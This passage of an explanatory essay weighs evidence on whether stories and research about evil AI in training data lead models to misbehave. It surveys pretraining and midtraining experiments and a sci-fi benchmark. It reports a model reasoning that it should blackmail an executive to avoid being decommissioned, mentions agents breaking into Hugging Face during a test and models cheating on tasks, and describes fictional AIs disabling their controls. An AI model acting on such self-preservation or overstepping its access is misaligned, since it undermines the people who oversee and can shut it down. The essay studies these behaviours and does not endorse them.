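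Omohundro's argument about AI drives is another possible explanation. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do this once it is decommissioned, and that it should therefore use Johnson's affair against him. M-5 reasons in much the same way when it says it must survive to protect people. The model may have copied this reasoning from a story or a paper on AI safety, but it could also have worked the reasoning out from the goal in its instructions. The effect of the name is weak evidence against the model having worked it out, since a threat to a goal is just as serious whatever the AI is called.

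The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which hadn't received this training. A zero is therefore better evidence about Opus 4.5's behavior than about that of the two earlier models.

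### Raising models on different accounts of AI

Anthropic changed the training text of models that were already finished or nearly finished. A more direct test is to train several models from scratch, each with different text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The models are small by current standards, and each cost about $35,000 to train.

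The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents, using a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's. Each set made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

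The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible answers. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The main set had 2,671 questions, and the artificial documents covered the same scenarios. Another 1,503 held-out questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents about them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the results on the main questions after all the models had received the same further training as assistants.

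| Text about AI in the training data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned AIs added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 45% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI makes models behave worse, because the researchers removed real documents instead of adding artificial ones. The improvement also appeared on the held-out questions, but most of it disappeared after further training, which shrank the gap between the first two models from 14 percentage points to 4.

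The third row fits the hypothesis less well. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate on the main questions by only 6 points and had no effect on the held-out ones. Each question has two answers, so a model that guessed would score 50 per cent, and 51 per cent isn't evidence that this model prefers to misbehave. After further training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that training on a lot of text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they don't have a clear explanation.

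The last row supports the hypothesis more strongly. When the researchers used the documents about misaligned AIs only in the final 9 per cent of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned answer well over half the time, even on held-out questions, and it still did worse than the ordinary model after further training. It was trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents as the model in the third row, so timing seems to matter more than quantity. Novels and film scripts are normally scattered throughout pretraining, so the third row is the closer comparison for science fiction.

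Choosing A or B is also very different from blackmailing someone. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say that models of this size can't handle realistic tests in which an AI has to carry out a plan.

### Does the effect survive in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a model that could take more realistic tests. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Using documents written by Tice and colleagues, the researchers trained one copy on those about aligned AIs, another on those about misaligned AIs and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies to solve mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

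On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than those of Tice's models. That order did not hold in more realistic tests. In a version of the blackmail scenario, the copy that had read about aligned AIs behaved best, but the copy that had read about misaligned AIs also did better than the one that had read about neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did best. When the models had to act on their own, the three behaved about equally well on average.

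OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may simply make a model more aware that alignment is an issue. They used only one collection of documents, added late in training, so a different collection might have had a larger effect. Still, their experiment is the closest anyone has come to checking Tice's results on a commercial-sized model, and it gives little reason to think that training a model on stories about a blackmailing AI makes it blackmail people.

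How a document describes the misbehaviour may also matter. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in which AIs behave badly only in a special research mode, marked by an invented word. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. It also showed less of the wider misbehaviour that training on dangerous advice can cause. But the method didn't work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one, and telling the model during training that it was supposed to give bad advice worked at least as well.

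Researchers also disagree about when in training to give a model better material. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about aligned AIs near the end of pretraining achieved most of the benefit. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the training documents, including all those rated as harmful. In the comments, an assistant considers the text in light of a written set of values. Models with up to 3 billion parameters made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas if they were trained on the comments from the beginning, but not if the comments were added only at the end. Adding them at the end was enough to make the models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

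These comments are more like a teacher's margin notes than stories about AI, which may be why the two studies differ. Instead of removing dark stories from the training data, a developer could add similar comments to them, such as a note to *The Terminator* about what Skynet did wrong. Nobody has tested whether that would help.

### Fiction, journalism or safety research?

Kutasov and colleagues name science fiction as the most likely source, but they didn't train a model without it. When Anthropic announced the findings on X, it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That could include a film script, a newspaper article about killer robots or a research paper about how an AI might deceive its developers.

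Tice and colleagues don't separate these either. Their filter removed all three, and their artificial documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. They also based their questions on writing about AI safety. The example about the successor comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project that reads much like a story but is meant as a forecast. The results are therefore better evidence about the whole public discussion of AI than about novels and films.

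One of their smaller experiments tested fiction separately, but only fiction about good AIs. They added a kind, dependable AI to 5,219 stories from public-domain literature, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example. Training on these stories improved the model's answers much less than training on the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and that a small model may not generalize from a friendly companion on the Mississippi to an AI about to be shut down. If bad examples work in the same way, a research paper that explains in detail how an AI would resist shutdown might have more influence than a novel in which one does, but nobody has tested this.

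Researchers could settle part of the question by training three more models of the same size, removing only fiction from the first model's training data, only journalism from the second's and only safety research from the third's. At $35,000 each, the models would cost about $105,000. The harder part would be sorting the documents, because a review of *The Terminator* is journalism about fiction, and safety researchers often mention Skynet to explain what they don't mean.

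Anthropic's announcement quickly led to arguments about who was responsible. Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Musk, who has given similar warnings, added, "Maybe me too." Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused the company of blaming humanity's collected writing instead of taking responsibility for its product. The criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic chose what to train the model on. But Kutasov and colleagues say that the company's safety training had a gap, and most of their post is about how to fill it.

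The Next Web adds that Kyle gets the same threatening email whether the model wanted to survive or was only playing a character who did. But the difference matters to people trying to prevent more such threats. If the model was playing a character, giving it better characters to imitate might help, but if it worked out that blackmail served its goal, the developers also need to change how it pursues goals.

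### Does later training matter more?

Before Tice and colleagues published their results, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on how a finished model behaves. The group had a practical interest in the question because critics had told it that publishing scenarios like *AI 2027* might help bring them about.

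Its best example is Claude's concern for animals. Claude cares more about animal rights than most people who write on the internet do, and most fictional robots have other interests, so Claude probably got this concern from Anthropic's later training. The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks. The model did cheat more, but even simple further training on how to behave removed most of the effect.

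This explains well why ordinary chatbots don't talk like Skynet. It is less reassuring about the blackmail test, where the problem seems to have been that later training hadn't covered the situation. The group also expects companies to devote a growing share of training to getting models to succeed at difficult tasks, and thinks this is more likely than any story to produce a machine that ignores its instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to understand their test fit that prediction better than they fit the plot of a film.

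The group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training data. That is a reasonable defence of one scenario or novel, but not of the whole genre, since Tice's filter removed about one document in eleven.

### Knowing the plot without following it

Language models have certainly learned these stories. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list 824 works in which an AI or robot makes an important decision. The works were mostly science fiction, but 95 were scientific books. Working from memory, the model then turned those decisions into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers. One question is what a defence network should do when it has decided that its creators are the greatest threat to global stability.

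On a smaller set of 51 questions, people marked which answers they would want a machine to choose. The fictional machines had made an acceptable choice 21.2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini did so 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when the researchers gave it a list of rules derived from the stories. Gemini can therefore learn what Skynet did without recommending the same thing.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model copies what fictional villains do. But giving a sensible answer to a question about right and wrong is easier than behaving well during a task. A prompt designed to make Gemini misbehave was also enough to lower its score without the rules to 23.3 per cent, about the same as the fictional machines' score.

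The 21.2 per cent isn't a reliable measure of science fiction either. The researchers asked for works with a memorable good or bad decision, which leaves out robots that do their jobs without incident. The model also got some of the plots wrong. In its version, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, which sounds more like Colossus. The researchers argue that such errors don't matter for a test of values, and they are probably right, but the errors make the benchmark a poor guide to the stories.

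### Better bedtime stories

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, thinks people should give AI better things to read. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) uses "imagination diet" to mean everything a person or a model takes in and later draws on to imagine what might happen. He compares the current diet of language models to a childhood in which parents talk almost entirely about the worst decisions people have ever made. He thinks removing the bad examples isn't enough, because a model also needs examples of people applying good values in particular situations.

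Tice's results support him on that last point, since adding documents about well-behaved AIs helped much more than removing most discussion of AI. His comparison with children is weaker, because a child who hears a frightening story can ask whether it is true, and a parent can explain why the villain was wrong. In ordinary pretraining, the story comes with no explanation unless somebody adds one, as Minder and colleagues did with their comments.

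Developers would also have to decide what counts as a good story, because the kindest machines in science fiction are often disobedient. Mike helps to overthrow the government that owns him, Murderbot secretly disables the module that controls it, and Number 5 runs away to Montana. Readers are meant to side with them and usually do, but a model that copied them would be disobedient too. Anthropic wants something different from Claude. In an example of a model's reasoning after the training on ethical advice, the model decides not to blackmail Kyle Johnson and accepts that the company has a right to shut it down.
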